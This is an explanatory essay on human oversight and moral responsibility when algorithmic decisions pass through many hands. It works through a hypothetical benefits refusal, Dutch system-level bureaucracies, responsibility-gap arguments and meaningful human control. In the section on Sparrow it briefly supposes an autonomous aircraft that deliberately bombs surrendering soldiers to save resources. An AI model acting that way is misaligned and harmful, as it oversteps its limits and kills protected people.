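# Human oversight and moral responsibility when an algorithmic decision is made in stages

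## What it means to stay responsible for an algorithmic decision

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person in which a computer system settles or strongly shapes the outcome by applying rules or a statistical model to data. Benefits agencies, banks, employers and police forces all make such decisions. The system need not contain any artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), includes fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic along with machine learning. Most of these decisions also involve people, often many. Much of the law and ethics of the subject concerns whether their involvement leaves someone answerable for the outcome in the ordinary way, or only appears to.

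In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman claims housing benefit. The agency's software compares the income she declared with her tax record, turns any mismatch into a score and recommends refusing every claim that scores above 70. Hers scores 74 because the tax record counts one payment twice. An official with eighty claims to clear that day sees the recommendation and clicks "refuse". The agency had looked for such software only because a minister had given it a savings target. It bought the software two years earlier without involving the official, and a designer at the supplier, not the agency, chose the threshold of 70. Who is responsible for the refusal?

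There is a case for holding each of them responsible. The letter would not have gone out without the official's click, and it carries the agency's name. If the designer had set the cut-off at 75, the official would never have seen a recommendation to refuse. The minister has never heard of the woman, but a minister who wants to save money on benefits wants, among other things, more claims to fail.

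The refusal of this woman's claim is a case decision, meaning the outcome for one identified person. Upstream choices are those people made before any case arrived: the savings target, the purchase, the cut-off, and the staffing budget that left the official with eighty claims a day. A level is any point in the chain at which someone makes a choice that shapes the outcome, from law and policy through design and deployment to the handling and review of the case. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market, as the supplier did here, and a deployer uses it under its own authority, as the agency does. The official is the reviewer, who checks the system's output in the individual case and may be able to override it, meaning replace it with a different outcome.

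### Four kinds of responsibility

Some of the disagreement about who refused the claim is about what "responsible" means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with the story of a drunken sea captain, and *Hart on Responsibility*, a critical study of his scheme, starts from that story. The captain is responsible for the passengers' safety, loses the ship, holds the winter storms responsible and is found legally responsible in court. The word has a different meaning each time. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list of kinds of responsibility to automated systems and gives a test for each.

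Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to have. A person has it if their conduct was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome, even if it was not the main cause. Setting the cut-off at 70, buying the software and making the click all meet this test. Setting the minister's target meets it only if somebody acted on the target. If the supplier ships every copy of the software with the cut-off at 70, and the agency would have bought it anyway, the target was not a cause of this refusal.

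Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The official's role is to check recommendations. Porter and colleagues say that any such assignment should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. With eighty claims a day, the task may not be achievable, and a target for clearing them may conflict with the duty to check them. So one can agree that checking was the official's job and still say that the agency should not have assigned it in that form.

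On this account, moral responsibility has two grades. An outcome is attributable to someone when their own voluntary conduct brought it about, so that it makes sense to ask for their reasons. They are accountable for it, and open to blame, only if they also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it doesn't follow that they are to blame for it.

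Legal responsibility means liability to a sanction, such as punishment or an order to pay compensation. To establish negligence, for example, a claimant has to show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Porter and colleagues leave out public law, which governs public bodies. That is a large omission for a benefit claim, where the usual question is whether the agency had the power to decide and used it lawfully. A court can set a refusal aside without finding that any individual official did wrong. Institutions can be legally responsible because the law treats them as persons, but software cannot be. On Porter and colleagues' account, software can cause a refusal and perform a task, but it has no duties, and nobody can sensibly blame it because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

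### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have acted freely (the control condition) and been aware of what they were doing (the knowledge condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

The encyclopedia's example for knowledge is John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But that excuse is much weaker if his ignorance is his own fault, say because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored the warning sign above the button. Similarly, the official sees a score of 74 on the screen but not the double-counted payment that went into it.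 If the tax record is two clicks away and the official never opens it, the ignorance may be culpable. If the agency configured the screen so that officials cannot open the record, the official has a good excuse, and the next question is whether the person who configured the screen is responsible.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be blameworthy, and the answer matters a great deal for people involved in the earlier stages of a decision. Some hold that the person must have believed that an event of exactly the kind that occurred might follow. Others think it enough to have believed that someone might come to harm, and many writers require only that the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm, whether or not they did. The designer could not have known about this woman, but could well have known that some sound claims would score above 70, since no cut-off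 sorts perfectly. On the looser views, knowing that would be enough to meet the foresight requirement.

Control is harder to define. For Porter and colleagues, it means that the person could practically have chosen not to bring the outcome about, for instance because nobody was coercing them. An official who is formally allowed to override the algorithm, but whose manager reverses every override, does not obviously meet that standard. Yet the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible even when they could not have done otherwise, provided that they acted for their own reasons. On his view, if the official examined a claim, concluded that it should fail and refused it, the official is still responsible for the refusal, even though the manager would have forced the same result.

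Both conditions appear to affect how responsible people feel when they oversee machines. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an oversight experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, not how responsible they are. But it does suggest that taking away a reviewer's options also changes how the reviewer understands the job.

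### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation commonly distinguish three forms of human oversight by where the person stands in relation to a "loop". The image comes from control engineering, where a sensor sends signals to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. It spread partly through the debate on autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and use force only on a human command.

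| Form | What the person does | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each case before the outcome takes effect | The official must click before any letter goes out |
| On the loop | Monitors the system and intervenes when something looks wrong | Letters go out by default, and a supervisor can stop one |
| Over the loop, or in command | Sets aims and limits beforehand and reviews totals afterwards | A manager approves the cut-off and reads the monthly refusal figures |

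AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* makes much the same distinctions, but usage is not settled. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI name in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command approaches. As *Human Agency and Oversight* words them, being on the loop includes intervening during the system's design, and being in command includes deciding when and how to use the system at all. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. A reader who meets these phrases in a policy document should check which meaning its drafters intended.

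Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two forms more clearly by asking what happens if the person does nothing. With a person in the loop, no decision is made until they act, whereas with a person on the loop, the decision goes ahead unless they step in. On an older ten-level scale of automation, this difference is just another step, from a computer that acts if the human approves to one that gives the human a short time to veto. If the official is inattentive, the woman whose claim scores 74 is left waiting under the first form and refused under the second.

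A person can be a gate without examining what they approve. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on their scheme, adds that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify the same arrangements by how much the person can change. Someone who can only stop the process is doing "trivial monitoring", someone who takes over at the end and picks the outcome performs an "endpoint action", and someone who goes back and forth with the system, influencing its work along the way, has an "involved interaction" with it. An official who can send or withhold a refusal letter, but cannot award the benefit, is therefore correctly described both as an indispensable gate under Baum and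 Laux's scheme and as a trivial monitor under Chiodo and Müller's.

A person over the loop sets constraints for a live system in a particular setting. Baum and Laux call this "anticipatory" oversight and include only constraints that people can later revise; a choice that nobody can revisit counts as design. This oversight can change the process but cannot correct the current case. A manager who reads that refusals rose last month may lower them next month, but cannot tell from that figure that one woman's payment appeared twice.

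An agency can have all three forms at once. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the report of a research seminar, notes that oversight can run across several layers and several people's roles. This is one reason to distrust the phrase "human in the loop" when it is used on its own. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects that the phrase reassures people without telling them what the human sees, when that person can intervene or whether intervening has any effect. It proposes dropping the metaphor for decision systems altogether. That may be impractical when so many laws and guidelines already rely on the phrase, but the paper's questions are the right ones to ask anyone who uses it.

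### Three senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" causes similar trouble. Applied to a system, it means operating without human intervention. A 2023 UK government white paper, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, describes autonomous systems as able to "make decisions without the express intent or ongoing control of a human". The benefits software has little autonomy in this sense because it only makes recommendations.

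For a reviewer, autonomy means independent judgment. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist who reads the scan and the patient's history alongside the software's flags with a surgeon who sees the patient's organs through a digital overlay. The radiologist can form a view that differs from the machine's, while the surgeon's view depends on the machine's picture from the start. An official who sees only a score is closer to the surgeon, except that the surgeon also sees the patient. The EDPS rejects the assumption that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it. When an operator accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, which is known as automation bias, the process is in effect automated.

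The claimant also has autonomy, in the sense of control over her own life, and this is the human autonomy that oversight is meant to protect under the European guidelines. It can be reduced even when the other two are intact. For example, a conscientious official working without software can apply a harsh rule correctly and leave her unable to pay the rent.

### Two claims to test

People who defend the use of these systems tend to rely on one of two claims. The first is that a human reviewer keeps the outcome within existing moral and legal responsibility, because an official made the decision, as with any earlier refusal.

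Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that, to reduce risk, a person overseeing a system needs the causal power to change the result, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. The first three together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also means well. A well-meaning official who cannot prevent a wrongful refusal is therefore not responsible for it. This is mostly persuasive, but it fits poorly with culpable ignorance, because an official who skipped the training may be useless as a safeguard and still deserve blame. Porter and colleagues warn that blame can also be unfair, since the person nearest the outcome is the easiest to blame and often not the most at fault. If the official has a full excuse and nobody at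 an earlier stage meets the conditions for responsibility either, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody is responsible for a harm that someone ought to answer for.

The other claim is that the human decision to put a system into use keeps the outcome within existing responsibility even when nobody reviews the individual case. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make an argument that would support this claim in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that when an AI agent acts too often for anyone to check each step, whoever sets the terms on which it operates must answer for what it does, at fault or not, because they had the chance to take precautions beforehand. Answering here means owing the affected person an explanation, which is less than accepting blame. In their running example, a research leader has a software agent that handles her mail, and she clearly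 had that chance because she alone is in charge. The benefits agency, the supplier and the minister all had that chance, which raises the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed.

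## How one decision is made up of choices at several levels

The official who refused the housing benefit claim worked with rules, a caseload and a cut-off that other people had chosen. Before computers, an official in that post had far more discretion (room to choose between lawful outcomes), much of which now belongs to people who never see a claim.

### From street level to system level

The best-known account of this change, Bovens and Zouridis's *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), comes from the Netherlands and builds on the work of Michael Lipsky. Lipsky argued in 1980 that welfare workers, police officers and other "street-level bureaucrats" in effect make policy, because general rules never settle every case. Bovens and Zouridis sort agencies by how much these officials still do. In a street-level bureaucracy, case officers handle each case and computers at most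 store the data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the computer assesses the case, and officials mostly enter data or accept its results. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles routine cases, and staff design and maintain the systems, manage the flow of work, or deal with questions and objections from the public.

At first, street-level officials decided Dutch student grants by judging each applicant's talent and need. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, phoned students to ask how they were getting on, and sometimes gave a young woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for university.

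The grants office brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But a computer can print a decision only if someone has sorted decisions into standard types. Sorting them requires a standard way of assessing cases, which requires standard data, so each automated step pushed the office to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible for every grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 act laid down the assessment in detail. After that, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and an official looked at an application only if the student objected. By 2002 students were entering the data themselves and the clerks were disappearing too.

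Speeding fines in the Netherlands changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a driver could settle for a warning. If the driver didn't pay the ticket, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge might hear any case that remained. That year, the country moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Now a camera photographs the number plate and a collection agency's computers send out a fixed fine. If the driver appeals, a prosecutor is the first person to consider the circumstances. Prosecutors could once reduce a fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing, but the new law doesn't allow this.

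Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where software fully supported them. But they argue that discretion has moved from case officers to designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who now decide what a vague term means in code and which agencies' records to link. The designers of the student grants system, for example, coded the rules on travel expenses according to their own reading, which the administrative court later rejected. A designer who misreads a rule gets it wrong for every student to whom it applies, not just for those whose cases one officer handles.

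Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and they leave open whether it will also come to apply to teaching, nursing or policing. A rule of the form "if income is below this amount, pay that amount" converts easily into code, but a law that lists interests for an official to weigh does not.

### Down the chain

The hypothetical benefits agency has nine levels between the law and the final outcome.

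| Level | Who chooses | What the choice fixes for later levels | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | Who qualifies and on what conditions | Vague terms, and exceptions if the law allows any |
| Target and budget | Ministers and senior managers | Savings to find, staff to pay | How to find the savings |
| Rules or model | Programmers, lawyers, data scientists | One reading of the law, or one outcome to predict | Whatever the specification omits |
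| Data and threshold | Designers, often the supplier's | Which facts count and how many claims the software flags | Local settings, if the supplier offers them |
| Purchase and configuration | Managers and procurement staff | Who can change the settings and what officials see | How officials use the screen |
| Data entry | Clerks, claimants, other agencies | The recorded facts | Corrections, if someone spots the error |
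| Output | Nobody at the time; the software applies earlier choices | The recommendation, and which claims reach a person | Whether to follow it |
| Review | The case officer | The decision in the letter | Whether the claimant appeals |
| Appeal | A tribunal or court | The outcome of this claim | Whether the agency changes the system |

**Targets and budgets.** A savings target doesn't change anyone's entitlement, but it affects which mistakes an agency looks for. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) compares six American systems and argues that officials can count money saved and violations detected within a budget cycle, but can't easily show that a crisis was prevented. Ordinary budget pressure therefore favours systems that look for people to refuse.

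Dedyaev classifies systems by who bears the burden of a false positive, which at the benefits agency is an eligible claim that the software flags. A homelessness prevention programme in Los Angeles County deliberately places that burden on the state. Michigan's MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, placed it on claimants and falsely accused tens of thousands of them. A single administrative decision switched MiDAS on, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Six cases are too few to establish a general drift towards control, but these two show that the same kind of software can have very different effects depending on what managers want from it.

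The staffing budget is also a choice about who gets help. To find more of the people in greatest need, an agency can screen a larger share of the population or predict more accurately who they are. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares these options using a "prediction-access ratio", which is the gain from a given increase in screening capacity divided by the gain from a given improvement in prediction. If the ratio is above 2, the extra capacity is the better purchase as long as it costs no more than twice as much. An agency that buys a better model when it should have hired caseworkers will miss people it could have found, even if the model is as accurate as the supplier promised.

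**Turning law into code.** Even plain rules need interpretation. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford's Uehiro blog, describes an American experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets from the same car's speed readings over an hour-long commute. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Among other things, the programmers had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or many, because the people who wrote the law had never needed to specify this.

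In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy statute into a tool that advises debtors. The passage deals with debts from fraud, family support and student loans, and a correct tool has to consider each separately. Only two teams managed this, one of the nine made up of computer scientists and one of the six that paired a computer scientist with a law student. Adding someone with legal training did not noticeably help, mostly because the law students' outlines left gaps that the computer scientists filled with guesses.

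The statute also lets a court cancel a student loan for "undue hardship", which is a vague term. Most of the computer scientists' teams copied the phrase into a question and left debtors to interpret it. Five of the six mixed teams replaced the judges' standards with stricter ones that were easier to code. Many of the law students swapped "minimal standard of living" for the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. An agency that tests its software properly may do better than students on a short project. Still, the teams made the law harsher only because they wanted clean categories, and they didn't notice their errors, so a claimant could lose money because of a policy that nobody meant to adopt.

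**Choosing what to predict.** With machine learning there may be no written rule to translate, but somebody still has to choose an outcome for the model to predict. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, discusses an American healthcare system that wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from a programme of extra care. The developers had the model predict healthcare costs. Black patients cost less than equally ill patients of other races, partly because they received less care, so the model underestimated how much they would benefit. The chapter points out that the healthcare system may have wanted to cut costs, though the usual explanation is that the developers made a mistake. If cutting costs was the goal, the model was doing what its owners wanted, and the objection is to that goal.

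**Purchase.** Governments buy most of their AI tools from outside vendors, as Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024) note in a study of procurement by US cities, so a supplier's employee can set a public agency's cut-off. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) write in *Procurement as Policy* that American agencies usually have no say in the training data, the confidence thresholds, or the balance between wrongly flagging people and wrongly passing them. They cite a study in which researchers requested records on six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and details of its development.

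Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that Wisconsin's courts used in sentencing. Wisconsin bars judges from using gender as a sentencing factor, yet a defendant's challenge went to the state's supreme court without anyone establishing how COMPAS took gender into account. They argue that agencies should make choices of this kind the way they make other policy, with expert advice, public participation and recorded reasons. Current purchasing rules mostly protect price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract.

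**Data from other agencies.** *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), which revises Bovens and Zouridis's earlier account, found that the Dutch system-level agencies had joined into chains, in which one agency's output is another's input. When a child is born, the municipality registers the birth and sends the data to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays child benefit. A computer made 77% of the bank's decisions on these claims in 2014. The bank then notifies another agency, whose computers start preparing a claim for a means-tested supplement.

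Taxes work similarly. Employers' payroll software supplies the figures, a computer decides about 90% of the 11 million annual returns, and the result becomes the citizen's official income, which other agencies use for their means tests. Those agencies usually don't check the data. The citizen is supposed to notice mistakes, but some of the systems cannot delete a wrong entry even after the agency has withdrawn the decision behind it, so staff can only attach a note. The woman whose payment appears twice in her tax record could easily meet the same error at several agencies.

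A form can also distort a case by having no place for the relevant fact. In an example from the textbook chapter, an assessment for state-funded care asked whether the person had any foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. However, Zouridis and colleagues observe that where the law is complex, staff may still steer the result by how they describe a case to the system. This preserves some discretion, but a supervisor who reads the file will see only a correct calculation from the recorded facts.

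Software often selects the cases that people see. At the Dutch tax authority, fraud-risk rules are used to send some returns to an official and process the rest automatically. Zouridis and colleagues include data analysts among those who have gained discretion, because the patterns analysts find increasingly determine which cases get a closer look. A case officer who is free to decide every case they receive may still have no say in which cases those are.

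The law still puts ministers and top managers in charge, and they must approve every new application or link between agencies. But this approval may give them little control. In the two Dutch systems, which had grown over many years, even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software, so a minister who approves such a system can't know in any detail what it does.

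Newer software may partly reverse this movement by returning discretion to the individual case, though not to a person. An official who tells an AI agent to "have a look at the proposals" leaves the agent to decide what to do with them. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, ran ten language models 2,400 times in simulated public services, such as planning hospital staffing. Given open-ended instructions, the agents read the records in 97% of runs but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 19%. When told to summarise the files, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the main records in only half. Most of these models were small or already dated, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. But an official who types a vague instruction is now making an upstream choice, probably without thinking of it as one.

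**Review and appeal.** Reviewers seldom have unlimited freedom to override the system. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and Das (2026) model a caseworker who has a limited number of overrides to use over a period. The best policy in their model is to override only when the expected benefit exceeds a threshold, which changes with the caseworker's situation. They also prove that, for a broad class of benefit distributions, an ideal caseworker's override rate depends on the shape of the distribution and not on the size of the benefits. If this holds even roughly for real caseworkers, a manager can't infer from a low override rate that the system's mistakes are minor.

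An appeal may be the first time anyone considers the whole case. Zouridis and colleagues warn that the detailed rules needed for automation also narrow what a judge can decide. Yet a court can reject the reading of the law on which the software relies, as the ruling on student travel expenses showed. A case officer lacks that power, and a court can use it only if somebody appeals.

### Strategic and practical decision-makers

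Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, argue that the case officer may have more power than anyone intended. They distinguish a strategic decision-maker, who chooses an algorithm to serve a social goal, from the practical decision-makers, who review its recommendations and decide about individuals. In their example, politicians or regulators adopt a system that recommends training for job seekers, and caseworkers around the country make the final decisions.

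If caseworkers can override recommendations at will, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the result. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that even when caseworkers may change only a small fraction of recommendations, a strategic decision-maker who ignores what they will do can choose the wrong algorithm.

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested how much a few overrides can matter, using a standard dataset of 506 housing records as a stand-in for people. They trained models to classify the records accurately while limiting how far the results depended on two sensitive attributes, one of them the racial make-up of the area. Models that gave these aims quite different weights still agreed on at least 99% of decisions. A reviewer who changes one decision in a hundred could therefore, in effect, replace the policy-maker's priorities with different ones. In another test, simulated reviewers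 corrected recommendations to match the answers in the data, and the fairness measures got worse because the data were biased. So a conscientious caseworker can be right about each person and still undermine a goal for the whole population. The researchers conclude that caseworkers need to know what the policy is for and what their colleagues are deciding.

The experiment used housing records rather than data about job seekers, and no actual caseworkers took part. It also measures reviewers' influence on aggregate outcomes. If reviewers change 1% of decisions, the other 99% of people get what the algorithm recommended, so caseworkers can have a real effect on a policy without changing the decisions most claimants receive.

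### An invented example: two thresholds

Suppose the benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are ineligible. Setting A uses the cut-off of 70, which flags 80% of the ineligible claims and 5% of the eligible ones. A reviewer checks every flagged claim and clears 30% of the eligible ones but none of the ineligible ones. Setting B raises the cut-off to 80, which flags 60% of the ineligible claims and 1% of the eligible ones, and the agency refuses every flagged claim without review.

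| | Setting A, with a reviewer | Setting B, no reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claims flagged | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Eligible claims flagged | 4,900 | 980 |
| Wrong flags cleared on review | 1,470 | 0 |
| Eligible claims refused | 3,430 | 980 |
| Ineligible claims paid | 400 | 800 |

Under A, the software wrongly flags 5% of 98,000 eligible people, or 4,900, and these make up three quarters of its flags. The reviewer clears 1,470 of them, but A still refuses 2,450 more eligible people than B does with no reviewer. The woman who scored 74 is one of the 4,900, so under A she depends on the reviewer to clear her, while the software would not flag her under B.

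Under B, the agency pays 400 more ineligible claims than under A. Anyone who prefers A must think that paying one ineligible claim is at least six times as bad as refusing an eligible one. Some people may think so, for instance if the typical ineligible claim is a large fraud and the typical wrongful refusal is quickly corrected on appeal. But this is a value judgment, and in this example a designer at the supplier made it by entering a number.

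The comparison depends on the 30%. If the reviewer cleared 90% of the wrong flags, A would refuse only 490 eligible people and would beat B on both counts. For A to match B's 980, the reviewer would have to clear 80%. How close real reviewers come to that is an empirical question, and presumably depends on how long they have for each case.

The budget also determines how much time officials have to review each flag. Setting A produces 6,500 flags. If the agency pays for 8,000 hours of review a year, roughly five full-time officials, each flag gets about 74 minutes, enough to open the tax record and perhaps phone the claimant. With 1,600 hours, or one official, each gets about 15 minutes. An official who has to clear eighty claims in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. Raising the threshold also gives reviewers more time per flag. Setting B produces only 2,180 flags, so one official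 could spend 44 minutes on each. If that official cleared 30% of the wrong ones, the number of eligible people refused would fall from 980 to 686. A higher threshold and human review can work together, but the people who set the threshold and the budget determine how much good a reviewer can do.

### What a case officer can still decide

For most claimants, earlier choices settle the outcome before any official opens the file. Under setting A, the software passes 93,500 claims that no reviewer sees, including 400 that should have failed. The case officer can influence only the 6,500 flagged claims, but can be decisive there. For example, whether the woman gets her housing benefit may depend on whether one official opens her tax record.

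That official can decide how to divide the available time among the day's claims, whether to ask for more evidence, how to record a fact that fits none of the boxes, and whether to override the algorithm. This assumes that the screen shows the record and that managers accept overrides. The official can't change the cut-off, choose which claims arrive or increase the time available.

The official also cannot correct the rule itself. Dedyaev points out that a street-level official could soften a rule for one person, whereas a rule in software stays the same until someone redesigns the system. If the tax record counts a certain kind of payment twice, a careful reviewer can correct the result for this claimant, but the software will flag the next one for the same reason. Such errors can affect a very large number of people, as they did in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that billed welfare recipients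 for debts they did not owe. An official who notices the pattern can report it, which may well do more good than any single override, but only if someone with authority over the system acts on the report.

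## When a person's control is enough for moral responsibility

A case officer who can clear an individual claim but cannot change the cut-off has partial control over the outcome. Whether that is enough for moral responsibility depends on what kind of control responsibility requires. Philosophers have debated this question in relation to machines since 2004, largely in response to the view that some machines leave nobody with enough control to be responsible.

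### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) begins with the usual conditions of control and knowledge, and he includes knowledge of the particular facts surrounding the act.

He adds that it is clear who controls an ordinary machine. The maker's manual lists what the machine will do in normal use, and an operator who relies on it takes over control and, with it, responsibility. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

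His next premise is that people with less control bear less responsibility. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician. Society would treat the loss as an accident and share the cost.

The final premise is that learning machines take control away from both maker and operator. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns a tower's traffic by trial and error and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making the executive miss a meeting, which proves expensive. The maker could not have predicted this, because the system has changed its own settings since installation. The error also isn't a defect in the usual sense, because the system learns by making errors. A human supervisor can't always step in, because some machines act too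 fast and others are useful because no expert is available, like a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas without a pathologist. Matthias concludes that no one is responsible for some harms. He thinks society cannot give these machines up, so moral practice and the law will have to deal with this gap in responsibility.

The loss of control comes in degrees. Anyone with access to a program made of written rules can read and correct them. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers can only test it from the outside, and if it keeps learning in use, the tests go out of date. The software that scored the housing benefit claim at 74 uses a simple rule and a cut-off, so if nobody is responsible for that refusal, machine learning isn't the reason. A credit model that a bank trains once and then freezes is in between, because the bank may be unable to read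 it but can test it before using it.

The argument also depends on a strict view of foresight. The lift's maker cannot foresee this particular delay but can foresee that somebody will wait too long. Matthias replies that a statistic about how often lifts perform well is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one. But his own cancer example counts against this. Its programmers deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. He excuses them because they did the best anyone could. That may be right, but it defends a choice they made, and they could have been criticised for a worse one. So the argument shows that nobody controls the particular error, but leaves open whether someone is responsible for taking the risk of such errors.

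The claim that society needs the machines is also more plausible for exploring Mars than for assessing housing benefit, which officials can do by hand.

### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons and reaches a more drastic conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the aircraft does it.

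Sparrow argues that none of the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does. The more a machine acts on aims and beliefs it has formed itself, the less its conduct can be attributed to the people who built it or sent it out. In a passage that Danaher (2017) quotes in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Sparrow accepts that an army could insist on holding the officer responsible, but says that the officer would then sometimes bear the entire responsibility for acts beyond their control. Sparrow rules out the machine because nobody can punish it.

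Sparrow argues that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, the army treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives can't find out who killed them or why. He accepts that there may be nobody to blame for individual accidents, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical and concludes that armies should not use them. Requiring a human to approve each attack would solve the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement because combat moves too fast for it.

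*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption, and there is certainly a tension in it. If the aircraft makes its own decisions, it is hard to see why it is not responsible for them, and if it doesn't, it is carrying out somebody else's. Sparrow expects even very advanced machines to fall in a grey area between the two. Benefits software is far from that area, and he says himself that weapons which merely operate without immediate human control raise no new ethical question. Only his claim about what people are owed carries over to the benefits agency. Although losing a home is not like being killed, someone who loses one because of a state decision can also reasonably ask who made the decision and why.

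### Tracking and tracing

The most developed alternative to these arguments is an account of when people keep enough control, called "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and note that it still has no generally accepted definition. Meaningful human control is a different test from the legal one of meaningful human involvement, which concerns a person's influence on the decision in a case.

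Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the account that most later philosophers discuss. They argue that being in the loop is neither enough for control nor always necessary. A person whose task is to press a button when a light comes on, for example, may know too little to control anything. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an act when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process can fail to respond to reasons, as when an agoraphobic person sees good reason to go out and help someone in the street but is unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a single mind to a system of people, software and rules, and state two necessary conditions.

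The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Whether it meets the condition depends on what it would do if those reasons or facts were different. For example, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but it did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf, because it was tracking snow. A system need not be infallible to meet the condition, but it must be reliable enough for its purpose.

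The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, operates or deploys the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot who is locked into an automatic system during an emergency may be responsible because they failed to make a check before take-off. If the pilot reasonably relied on engineers who failed to do their own jobs, the engineers may be responsible instead.

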